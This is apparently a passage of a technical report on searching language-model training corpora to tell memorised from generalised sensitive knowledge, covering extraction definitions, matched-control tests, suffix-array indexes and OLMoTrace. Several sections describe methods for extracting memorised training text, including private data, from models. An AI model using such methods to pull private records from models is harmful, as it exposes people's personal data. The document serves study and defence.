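# Searching training data to tell memorised from generalised sensitive knowledge in language models

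## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, an ability it learns from an enormous body of writing. Along with grammar and general knowledge, it can learn things that people would rather not have spread, such as hazardous laboratory techniques or somebody's home address. When a model states something of this kind, it may be repeating its training text, or it may have put the answer together from other material. Searching the training text helps to tell which. The difference matters because a developer can remove a document before training the next model, but a conclusion that no document states is much harder to keep out.

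A model's behaviour is often a poor guide to what it has stored. Two models can both refuse to answer a medical question even though one has learned far less medicine than the other. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained two such models, each with 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets). One learned from unaltered educational web pages, and the other from the same pages with the medical words replaced by a placeholder. The filtered model scored at about chance on two medical examinations. It answered everyday health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Rathi and Radford then trained both models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer everything else normally.

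After that step, refusals from the filtered model, which was trained without medical text, read much like those from the unfiltered model. But the filtered model declined unseen health questions about twice as often, probably because medical words were unfamiliar to it and so easier to single out. Anyone judging by refusals alone would have concluded that the filtered model was more cautious, when it actually knew less about medicine.

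A model's internal activity only partly reveals whether it refused for lack of knowledge or for safety. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, each with one prompt about something fictional or unsupported, one asking for something real but sensitive, and two harmless controls. In all six models they examined, the internal shift that accompanied a refusal for lack of knowledge pointed in much the same direction as the shift for a safety refusal. The cosine similarity between them peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical directions. Later layers did carry features that distinguished the two. But the fictional or unsupported prompts concerned things no training text could have covered, so the study doesn't show whether those features would also identify a real fact that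 a particular model lacks.

Both causes can be present in a commercial model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scrubbing sensitive personal data from the pretraining text and then adding safety training. If a Beam model declines to give someone's address, it may have stored the address or never learned it.

### Training, refusal and openness

The training corpus is all the text that a developer used to train a model. Developers measure it in tokens, the units a model reads and predicts. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Most of the corpus is used in pretraining, when an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across web pages, code, academic papers and other text. Mid-training continues on a smaller, more specialised mix. The term has no standard definition, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*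 (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) records that the mid-training text for OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), included Stack Exchange questions and curated mathematics. In post-training, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks whose results a program can check.

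These stages differ enormously in size. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for one model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains about 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, 34 billion of mid-training text and 1.6 billion of post-training text, in about 3.2 billion documents. Earlier studies reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) indicate that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. A search still has to cover the smaller stages. When an OLMo model solved a competition mathematics problem, Liu and colleagues found one step of its calculation word for word in the post-training data.

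Refusal comes mainly from post-training. It is a trained tendency to decline a request, whether or not the model could fulfil it. A jailbreak test is an evaluation that tries to get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, and much of the present evidence about whether a model is safe to release comes from tests of this sort. If such a test draws out a correct answer, the model could produce it all along. If the test draws out nothing, the refusal may have held, or there may have been nothing behind it. (How far anyone can trust such tests is a separate matter; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it "still challenging" to evaluate the robustness of safeguards reliably.)

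Searching the training corpus to see what lies behind a refusal requires access to that corpus, and most developers do not publish it. Anyone can download, run, probe and retrain an open-weight model, but the weights do not come with a list of the training data. A fully open model also comes with its complete training corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) classes Olmo, Marin and Apertus as fully open, and Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 as open-weight only. *Introducing Olmicro* (Ai2, 30 November 2026) announced five more fully open models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 snapshots saved during their training. These models are small, though, and the systems that cause most concern about dangerous knowledge are larger and mostly closed. Direct evidence from training data therefore comes from models well behind the frontier.

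### What counts as sensitive

Sensitive content here means information whose release could cause harm, and it includes two different kinds, hazardous technical knowledge and private personal data. Copyrighted text is a third concern, more about who owns the words than what someone could do with them. Most research on memorisation grew out of privacy and copyright. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), is typical of this research. It treats memorisation chiefly as a source of leaked personal details and unauthorised copies, and lists how to distinguish "useful generalization from memorization" among the field's open questions.

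Methods from that research need adjustment before they can be applied to technical hazards. For copyright, the wording matters; *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) calls verbatim reproduction the primary legal issue and sets facts aside. A telephone number is useless with one digit wrong, and a model can hardly deduce it from general principles. A hazardous procedure, however, does the same harm in any wording, and a capable model might assemble it from individually innocuous pieces. A test that detects only copied strings can therefore miss a procedure that the model has reworded or assembled, which is the case that matters most for technical knowledge.

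Researchers commonly work with stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford used medicine because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used biology exam questions that experts had chosen as a harmless proxy for more dangerous knowledge. A simpler stand-in is enough to explain the ideas: the fact that the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle, was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The reader can imagine that this fact is worth keeping secret.

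### Where an answer can come from

Suppose a model states the Space Needle fact. The same answer could rest on quite different training corpora.

**Verbatim recall** means that the model reproduces a passage of its training data word for word or nearly so. Liu and colleagues found an instance in which an OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair." Their search tool located that exact string in the training data and displayed ten documents containing it, the most it retrieves for any one phrase.

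**Fact recall** means that the model states, in its own words, a fact from a training document. For example, a model might answer that Seattle got the Space Needle because of the 1962 exposition, after training on a document that describes the tower as a landmark that organisers commissioned for the fair. The answer and the document share no long string. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents about invented events, so that nothing in earlier training could supply the answers. They found that the conditions that help a model learn a fact can differ from those that help it learn a passage word for word. Bare lists of facts improved the models' answers least, and varied documents improved them more. This makes searching the training data harder, because the facts a model has learned best may be spread across many wordings.

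**Composition** means that the model joins facts that appear in separate documents but never together. For example, one page in a corpus might say that the tower was built for the Century 21 Exposition, and an unrelated page that this exposition was the 1962 World's Fair. A model that has learned both facts may answer that the tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair, even though neither page says so.

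**Inference** goes further and reaches a conclusion that no training document states. Suppose the imaginary corpus never mentions the tower's purpose, but does say that workers finished the tower a few months before the fair opened and that it stands on the former fairground. A person would guess the purpose from those facts, and a model might too. It is not yet known whether this happens with dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that has passed a filter.

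In this report, memorised knowledge means verbatim recall and fact recall, and generalised knowledge means composition and inference. A model can also answer from text supplied at run time, such as a page about the Space Needle that a user pastes into the conversation or a search tool fetches. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on a corpus without the hazardous-biology proxy text. The models lacked the knowledge when they had to answer unaided, but could still use it when the prompt contained it. Testing what a model learned from its corpus therefore requires first switching off search tools and checking what information the prompt contains.

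### A scale between copying and reasoning

The four routes from training have no sharp boundaries between them. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the example "Paris is the capital of France". A model must have learned this fact somewhere, which makes it memorised. Yet the model can use the fact in sentences it has never seen, so the knowledge is not tied to any one passage.

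Merullo and colleagues also measured the gradation in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They used curvature to find which parts of the weights many texts rely on and which serve only a few. Curvature is roughly how sharply the model's prediction error rises when one nudges the weights in a given direction, averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that many texts share keep a high average, while those that matter only to single passages mostly cancel out and end up low. The researchers then deleted low-curvature directions from three of the model's layers and tested the edited model.

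| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Factual recall sits between reasoning and recitation, as the scale would predict. Arithmetic is an exception because it fell further than factual recall, though few people would describe adding two numbers as remembering. Merullo and colleagues suggest that either the model had memorised the sums or exact calculation needs narrow, specialised machinery, but they can't tell which from their data. The ordering therefore shows how much a task depends on rarely shared parts of the weights, which overlaps with memorisation but is not the same thing.

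The edit barely reduced accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but cut accuracy on the rarest kind, such as who runs a given company, by 78%. The Space Needle is therefore a limited stand-in for sensitive knowledge. Many web pages mention the tower's origin, but a sensitive detail may appear in only a handful of documents. If so, a model's knowledge of it could be closer to rote memorisation than the tower example suggests.

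Other findings make these distinctions less clear. Memorisation can be looser than copying a single text, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports work in which models assembled a memory from several overlapping near-copies. Factual knowledge can depend on the order in which a fact was learned. Berglund and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), found that models which learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". A model with this weakness could state what the Space Needle was built for but be unable to name the tower built for the 1962 fair. Memorisation and generalisation can also overlap inside a model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the internal pathways for both in models that had memorised noisy training examples, and found that the pathways for generalising appeared to be contained in those for memorising.

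The question "did the model memorise this?" therefore seldom has a yes-or-no answer until someone specifies what must be matched and how closely. Three narrower questions are easier to work with.

Whether the content was in the training corpus is a question about text. For a fully open model, a search can largely answer it if the search also catches paraphrases.

A match in the training data does not by itself show that the model learned the information there. Liu and colleagues warn users of their tool against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output, because the model might have given the same answer without them. Showing that the documents caused the output requires an experiment, such as training comparable models with and without them.

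If a model has memorised a dangerous answer from a few documents, a developer can leave those documents out of the next training corpus and check whether the new model still gives the answer. If the model can derive the answer from ordinary textbooks, removing the documents that state it outright will achieve less, and the developer has to rely more on refusals and on controlling who can use the model.

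## When reproduced text counts as memorised

Researchers who study copying by language models distinguish three claims: a text was in the training corpus, the model memorised it, and someone can get the model to output it. A model can memorise a text only if it was in the corpus, and someone can extract the text only if the model memorised it. But a model does not memorise everything it trains on, and it can memorise passages that no practical prompt will extract.

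A text is a member if the training corpus contains it, within a stated tolerance for small differences. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely describes memorisation as a model giving a particular training text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised passage by prompting it.

Most experiments prompt the model with the opening of a passage and check whether it supplies the ending. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Under sampling, it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a passage may turn up in some attempts and not in others. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. If a model gives every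 correct token a 90% chance, sampling produces a given 10-token ending about 35% of the time and a given 50-token ending about 0.5% of the time.

### Older definitions of extractable text

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) gave the first definition of extraction for large language models in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They counted a string as extractable if some prompt made it the model's most likely continuation. They noted that any sentence could qualify, because many models will repeat a sentence when asked to, so they used only short prompts.

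That still left many false positives. GPT-2, the early OpenAI model they studied, gave high probability to text such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a single repeated phrase, which a model can continue without having memorised anything. So the researchers compared GPT-2's probabilities with those of a smaller model, or with how far a standard compression program could shrink the text, and kept only the outputs whose probability under GPT-2 was unexpectedly high by comparison.

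A second definition, from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), takes the prompt from the training data. A string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a *k*-token passage followed by that string, and the model produces the string under greedy decoding when given the passage. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. This became the standard measure, and researchers usually require at least 50 matching tokens, or roughly 37 words.

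Applying that definition requires the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) therefore distinguished text that a model reproduces when prompted with its own training data from text that an outsider can extract without access to that data. Earlier studies had found far more of the first kind. The attack on GPT-2 had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of the model's training data, because the researchers had to confirm each match by hand with a web search. The 2023 team tested models with public training data, where they could look up the outputs, and found that extraction was much more successful than earlier studies had been able to show.

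These definitions all specify when a model has reproduced a training text, but none includes a measure of how often the model would reproduce a similar text it had never seen.

### Completing text that was no longer in the corpus

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested the common argument that if a model can finish a long, distinctive passage word for word, the passage must have been in its training data. It tested this against the usual definition of membership, which relies on n-grams. (This is a different group from the one that built the OLMoTrace search tool.)

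An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. Under the n-gram definition of membership, a text is a member if it shares at least one n-gram with any document in the corpus, so the choice of *n* affects which texts count. For example, the sentence "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" has ten tokens if each word is treated as one. If *n* is 10, the sentence is a member only if a document contains all of it. If *n* is 5, a page saying that some other building "was built for the 1962" exhibition is enough.

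The team first trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced 151,598 passages this way. The team deleted those passages from the corpus, and in stricter versions also deleted any stretch of text that shared a shorter n-gram with them. Finally, they trained a new model from scratch on what remained and gave it the same prompts.

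| Text deleted | Share of corpus left | Deleted passages the new model still completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact 50-token matches | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69% | 1.1% |

Other model sizes gave similar results. After exact deletion, models with 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters still completed 40% to 48% of the passages.

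Looking at the surviving passages makes the percentages less surprising. After exact deletion, many were boilerplate, such as the citation line that a study-guide website prints under every book, or famous text, such as the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. After the strictest deletion, most were patterns, such as the ten times table, an alphabetical index or a list of consecutive dates. Liu and colleagues also picked six surviving passages at random from the three weaker filters, searched the corpus for text fewer than 20 token edits away, and found matches for all six. For example, one web page quoted the Sixth Amendment with a few words missing, so the exact filter didn't catch it.

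Liu and colleagues report finding no passage that called for creative generalisation, although their largest model was small by current standards.

The team also deliberately trained models to reproduce texts using only damaged copies that shared no n-gram of the chosen length with the originals. They took three recent texts that the models could not plausibly have seen, including a news article and a company blog post, and made up to 2,000 copies of each. In some copies they replaced part of the text with random tokens, and in others they switched letters between capitals and lower case. After brief further training on the copies, several models reproduced the original text. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced it word for word when random tokens had replaced about half of each copy. Cutting the text into short chunks and surrounding them with random tokens worked much less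 well.

Liu and colleagues conclude that n-gram overlap is a poor definition of membership, because it can class a text as absent when the corpus contains the information in it. A developer who deletes a sensitive document and trains a new model may therefore find that the new model still produces the text, because an altered copy remained in the corpus.

### Near-copies and predictable text

Cooper and colleagues disagree with researchers who took results like these to mean that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They give two reasons. First, they argue that a near-copy of a training passage is a member for practical purposes, because the model was trained on the content. They define membership by fixing a length, a way of counting differences and a tolerance. A text of that length is a member if it differs from at least one stretch of the corpus of the same length by no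 more than the tolerance; otherwise it is a non-member. Liu and colleagues had not removed near-copies before calling a passage a non-member, so a model that completed one of those passages may have memorised its content.

The two groups disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Liu and colleagues reported the near-copies themselves and blamed the definition. Someone also still has to choose the tolerance. In one of their book experiments, Cooper and colleagues allowed five token edits in a 50-token passage, whereas the near-copies that Liu and colleagues found could differ by up to 19. A study-guide citation with a different book's title in it could count as a copy under one limit but not the other. The copies with half their tokens replaced would fall outside any tolerance that strict, so this kind of definition catches accidental near-copies better than deliberate disguises. Cooper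 and colleagues acknowledge that the field keeps its tolerances low because it is hard to design a looser measure of similarity that detects memorisation without also counting generalisation.

Their second reason does not depend on the tolerance. A high probability is evidence of memorisation only if it exceeds the probability the model assigns to comparable text it was not trained on. They show this with a deliberately trivial experiment. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the Ai2 assistant model, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were too recent to be in it. It repeated 70.1% of the former exactly and 70.6% of the latter. Without the second set, the first result could have been mistaken for a very high rate of extraction.

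The same thing can happen with methods that researchers actually use. One published procedure searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a target text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the target. Its inventors reported success with a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model from Meta. They succeeded with the Gretzky line, but also with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this procedure can't establish that it did.

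The remedy is a matched comparison, which runs the same test on training text and on similar text the model was not trained on. Researchers had already used this as an informal check. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), by several of the same researchers, calls such runs negative controls and advises making a best effort to include them. Cooper and colleagues add a rule for turning the comparison into a decision.

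### The test, step by step

The candidate is the passage being tested, and the controls are similar passages that were not in the model's training data.

1. Choose the controls. They should share the candidate's source, format and length, and the model must not have trained on them. For a passage from an old Wikipedia entry, suitable controls come from entries written after the model's training data ended.
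2. Score every control. The score is typically the probability that the model, given the opening of the passage, produces the ending. The model, the kind of prompt and the decoding method have to be the same throughout.
3. Set the threshold. The researcher decides in advance what rate of false claims is acceptable, and that rate fixes which of the ranked control scores will serve as the threshold.
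4. Score the candidate in the same way. If its score is higher than the threshold, the researcher may claim that the model memorised it. If the score is equal or lower, the test supports no claim.

The result can also be written as a p-value, where *N* is the number of controls:

*p* = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (*N* + 1)

If two of 99 controls score at least as high as the candidate, then *p* = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the candidate were also an unseen passage, chosen in the same way as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the passages are ranked by score, so it would finish in the top three only 3% of the time.

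A researcher who accepts a 5% rate of false claims can therefore say that the model memorised this passage, because the candidate scores above the fifth-highest control, which is the threshold at that rate. At a 1% rate, the candidate would have to score above every control, and it does not. The smallest *p* that 99 controls can give is 0.01, so a claim at a 0.1% rate needs at least 999 controls.

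A value of 0.03 means that an unseen passage of the same kind would do this well 3% of the time, not that there is a 3% chance that the model did not memorise the passage. The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time, so someone who tested 1,000 sensitive passages at the 1% level should expect about ten false claims even if the model had seen none of them. Cooper and colleagues calculate that keeping the chance of even one false claim below 0.1% across 5,000 candidates by brute force would take about five million controls.

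The guarantee also depends on the quality of the controls. If they are harder to predict than the candidate for some reason unrelated to training, the threshold is too low and the test produces false claims of memorisation. If some of them were in the training data, the threshold is too high and the test misses real memorisation. Even recent controls may have this problem, because new pages often quote old ones.

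### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, before any training as an assistant. Its training data is public, so they knew which texts it included. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to supply either the next 10 tokens or the next 50.

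| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members reproduced under greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor, from the non-members | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a passage must exceed at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token endings, the false-positive floor, the rate for non-member controls, is about a quarter of the 7.54% rate for members. Researchers who tested only training text would have attributed the entire 7.54% to memorisation. The comparison cannot identify which reproduced passages are false positives. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain older text from the training data. With one-token endings, it completed 65% of members and 58% of non-members correctly.

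The lower half of the table uses the exact probability that the model produces each ending, instead of a single greedy attempt. Many 10-token endings are easy to guess, so one suggests memorisation only if the model is almost certain to produce it. The model gives hardly any unseen 50-token ending a noticeable probability, so even a one in 100,000 chance is a strong sign of memorisation. The longer endings therefore reveal more memorisation, although the model reproduces them far less often.

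A careful check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls were contaminated. Removing them raised the estimated share of memorised passages, at the strictest level the controls allowed, from 0.44% to 3.06%.

The sentence an OLMo model wrote about the Space Needle is about as long as the shorter endings. It is a member because it appears in the corpus. But it is also a common way to state a well-known fact, so a match of that length is weak evidence that the model memorised those words. This result is about prose, though. Controls made of unfamiliar telephone numbers would score very low, so a match of only ten digits could be strong evidence of memorisation.

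### Books that are memorised but out of reach

The p-value does not apply when measuring how much of one particular document a model has memorised, because there is no population to sample. Cooper and colleagues instead paired four books from the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 with later books by the same authors. They moved a window across each book, prompting the model with 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50. They used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for memorisation in the older one.

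First they had to remove familiar quotations from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the model's training data. If left in, a quotation like that could have pushed the threshold close to 1.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the cleaned thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Over 50 tokens, the upper threshold corresponds to an average probability of about 38% per token. By this standard, the share of the text that the model had memorised was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one window from the fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, cleared the threshold, although it was in the training data like the other three.

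A threshold based on the highest score in one comparison book is less reliable than one with a known error rate, because another new Dan Brown novel might have contained a more predictable sentence. But the result does not depend on borderline cases. When Cooper and colleagues multiplied each threshold by 100,000, the first three figures fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

Much of this memorised text would never appear in practice. If a passage has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and a 95% chance requires roughly 3/*p* attempts. For a probability of 10⁻²¹, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

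Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorised only if its score clears the threshold from the matched comparison and some procedure can produce it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. Taking 100,000 attempts as realistic, they found that 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualified word for word, and 18.7% if up to five token edits were allowed. The rest of the 68.5% is in the weights but cannot practically be extracted, at least by random sampling. A more systematic way of generating text, which used about as much compute as 20 samples, recovered passages amounting to 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed.

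If 100,000 attempts fail to produce a private record, that is some evidence that people who can only sample from the model are unlikely to obtain it. It is little evidence that the record left no trace in the weights, or that another extraction method would fail.

### What remains undecided when a passage fails

A passage that falls below the threshold may still be memorised, because the test limits false claims of memorisation but not missed cases. A different prompt might have raised the score. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing only the text in front of the prompt. Using 50,000 passages of web text and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the study measured the probability of a 32-token ending with nothing before the prompt, with a related document there, and with an unrelated one. Passages with high probabilities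 mostly kept them. Those near the cut-off often crossed it, more of them downwards than upwards, but in every setting some passages became extractable only when the extra document was present. The cut-off was a fixed probability, not one calibrated on unseen text, so some of those passages may have been predictable rather than memorised.

Researchers studying memorisation have generally preferred missing some cases to claiming too many. That suits copyright disputes, where experts now cite their papers in court. In a safety assessment, however, overlooking a memorised hazardous passage could be worse than wrongly suspecting one. An assessor could therefore accept a higher rate of false claims, but would then have more suspected passages to investigate.

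Sometimes there are no good controls. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in every large corpus, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare them with. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a looser standard, such as other detective fiction, and disclosing that choice. Sensitive technical writing could pose the same difficulty if new documents in a narrow field mostly repeat what older ones state.

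Another limitation is that the test checks wording, whereas a sensitive answer usually matters for its content. A model may have learned from a single page that Seattle's tower was built for the 1962 fair, and may output that fact in many different wordings, while giving the page's own sentences no more probability than an unseen page would get. The test would then not support a claim of memorisation, even though the model is recalling a fact from that page. Passing the test also doesn't rule out generalisation, because a model that can recite a textbook's derivation may also be able to work it out. Finding the source of a reworded answer requires searching the corpus for documents that state the same thing in any wording.

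## How a training corpus of trillions of words is searched

At two bytes per token, the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct fills about nine terabytes. Reading it once from a disk at one gigabyte per second would take two and a half hours. Search tools therefore use an index, a data structure built once that lets a program search the corpus without reading all of it. The main index for finding exact phrases is the suffix array, which dates from 1990.

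### A suffix array on ten words

Take a corpus of ten words about Seattle's 1962 World's Fair: "the fair opened in april the fair closed in october". A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the corpus, so this corpus has ten suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | april the fair closed in october |
| 2 | 8 | closed in october |
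| 3 | 7 | fair closed in october |
| 4 | 2 | fair opened in april the fair closed in october |
| 5 | 4 | in april the fair closed in october |
| 6 | 9 | in october |
| 7 | 10 | october |
| 8 | 3 | opened in april the fair closed in october |
| 9 | 6 | the fair closed in october |
| 10 | 1 | the fair opened in april the fair closed in october |

The suffix array is the middle column: 5, 8, 7, 2, 4, 9, 10, 3, 6, 1. Each number is the position where a suffix starts, so the program can read the suffix from the corpus instead of storing it separately.

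To find "the fair", the program starts near the middle, at row 5. The suffix there begins with "in", which comes before "the" in the alphabet, so the program discards rows 1 to 5. It then checks row 8, the middle of the remaining rows, where "opened" also comes too early. That leaves rows 9 and 10, which both begin with "the fair". Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are always next to each other, so the program can count the occurrences from the first and last matching rows. It reads their positions, words 6 and 1, from the array.

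This procedure is called binary search. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so doubling the corpus adds only one step. Searching ten words takes at most four steps, and searching a trillion takes about 40.

### From ten words to trillions

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for open training corpora with a combined 5 trillion tokens. Older tools counted phrases with a table of every word sequence up to a fixed length, usually five. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token sequences would fill 28 terabytes and still could not count a six-token phrase. The infini-gram index can count phrases of any length and takes about 10 terabytes for the same corpus. It uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the suffix array. A single machine with 128 processors built the index in about two days.

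An index of that size does not fit in working memory, so infini-gram keeps it on disk. Each step of the binary search takes two disk reads, one for a position in the suffix array and one for the words at that position. Infini-gram still counts a phrase's occurrences in that corpus in under 20 milliseconds on average.

Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on infini-gram, describes its origin in *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025). Larger models tend to finish a well-known proverb with its usual last word even when a user has asked for something else. Liu wanted to know whether they do this more persistently when the phrase is common in the training data, but no convenient tool could count how often a phrase appeared there. By July 2025, infini-gram's public service had answered more than 700 million queries.

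Even at seven bytes per token, an index of all of Common Crawl would be expensive to store. This public web archive, which supplies most pretraining corpora, holds about a petabyte of text, and Liu estimated that storing its suffix array in the cloud would cost $560,000 a month. A successor, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), instead uses an FM-index, which keeps only a sample of the suffix array and a compressed rearrangement of the text from which a program can reconstruct any passage. An FM-index can take up to 27 times less space. By mid-2025 Liu and his collaborators had indexed 46 terabytes of text this way.

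### OLMoTrace

Infini-gram can find a phrase, but the user has to know which phrase to look for. OLMoTrace starts from a model's whole answer and finds the training documents that share text with it, which is called tracing. Liu and colleagues describe five steps of tracing.

1. Find the maximal matching spans. A matching span is a run of tokens in the answer that also appears word for word in the training data. It is maximal if no longer matching span contains it. OLMoTrace ignores spans that start or stop inside a word or run on past the end of a sentence.
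2. Keep the least probable spans. The program looks up how common each token is in the training data and multiplies those frequencies together. It keeps the spans with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 450 tokens.
3. Retrieve documents. For each remaining span, the program fetches up to ten passages that contain it. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
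4. Merge. Overlapping spans become one highlighted stretch of the answer, and passages from the same document become one entry.
5. Rank the documents. The program uses BM25, a keyword formula described below, to put first the documents that best fit the user's question and the model's answer.

The second step favours long phrases and unusual words because it selects the phrases with the lowest probability, calculated by multiplying the frequencies of their words. A six-word phrase has a probability of 10⁻¹² if each word accounts for one in every hundred words of the corpus. Three rare words that each account for one in a million give 10⁻¹⁸, so OLMoTrace would select the shorter phrase first. The team initially tried keeping the longest phrases. Switching to the least probable ones raised the share of answers whose top document was relevant from 57.1% to 64.3%.

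The first step is by far the most demanding. A 450-token answer contains about 100,000 possible spans. The index is split into 12 parts, and looking up one span takes about 80 disk reads in each. Checking every span would therefore take 97 million reads, or 20 minutes on the disks Liu considered.

OLMoTrace avoids this with one lookup for each position in the answer, searching for all the text from that position to the end. The corpus almost never contains such a long string, but the binary search still ends where the string would belong in the sorted list of suffixes. The suffixes that share the most opening words with the string are closest to that place, so the longest match must be in one of the two neighbouring rows. The program only has to compare the string with those two rows and count how many opening tokens agree.

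Suppose a model trained on the ten-word corpus writes "the fair opened in october". The five lookups give:

| Search starts at | Best matching row | Longest match | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 10 | the fair opened in | Kept |
| fair | 4 | fair opened in | Dropped |
| opened | 8 | opened in | Dropped |
| in | 6 | in october | Kept |
| october | 7 | october | Dropped |

The program drops a match if it ends no later than one that started earlier, because the earlier match already contains it. The two remaining spans cover every word of the model's sentence, but the sentence is false because the fair opened in April, as recorded in the corpus.

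With this method, a 450-token answer needs about 430,000 disk reads instead of 97 million. The lookups are independent, so the program can run them in parallel. Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations with OLMo models, searching all 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the search took 4.46 seconds on average.

They also measured whether the documents were about the right subject, on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). A human expert gave the top documents an average of 1.90 under an early version of the settings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated the same early version 1.73 and the final version 1.82. In the final version, 63.3% of top documents scored 2 or 3, so more than a third were only loosely related or irrelevant. Liu gives the example of an answer saying that the singer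 Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy", where the quoted words may match a page about someone else. Even a high-scoring document may not support the answer, because the judges rated its subject and not its claims.

### Searches that allow for different wording

OLMoTrace would probably miss the source of a reworded answer, such as the earlier one that Seattle got the Space Needle because of the 1962 exposition.

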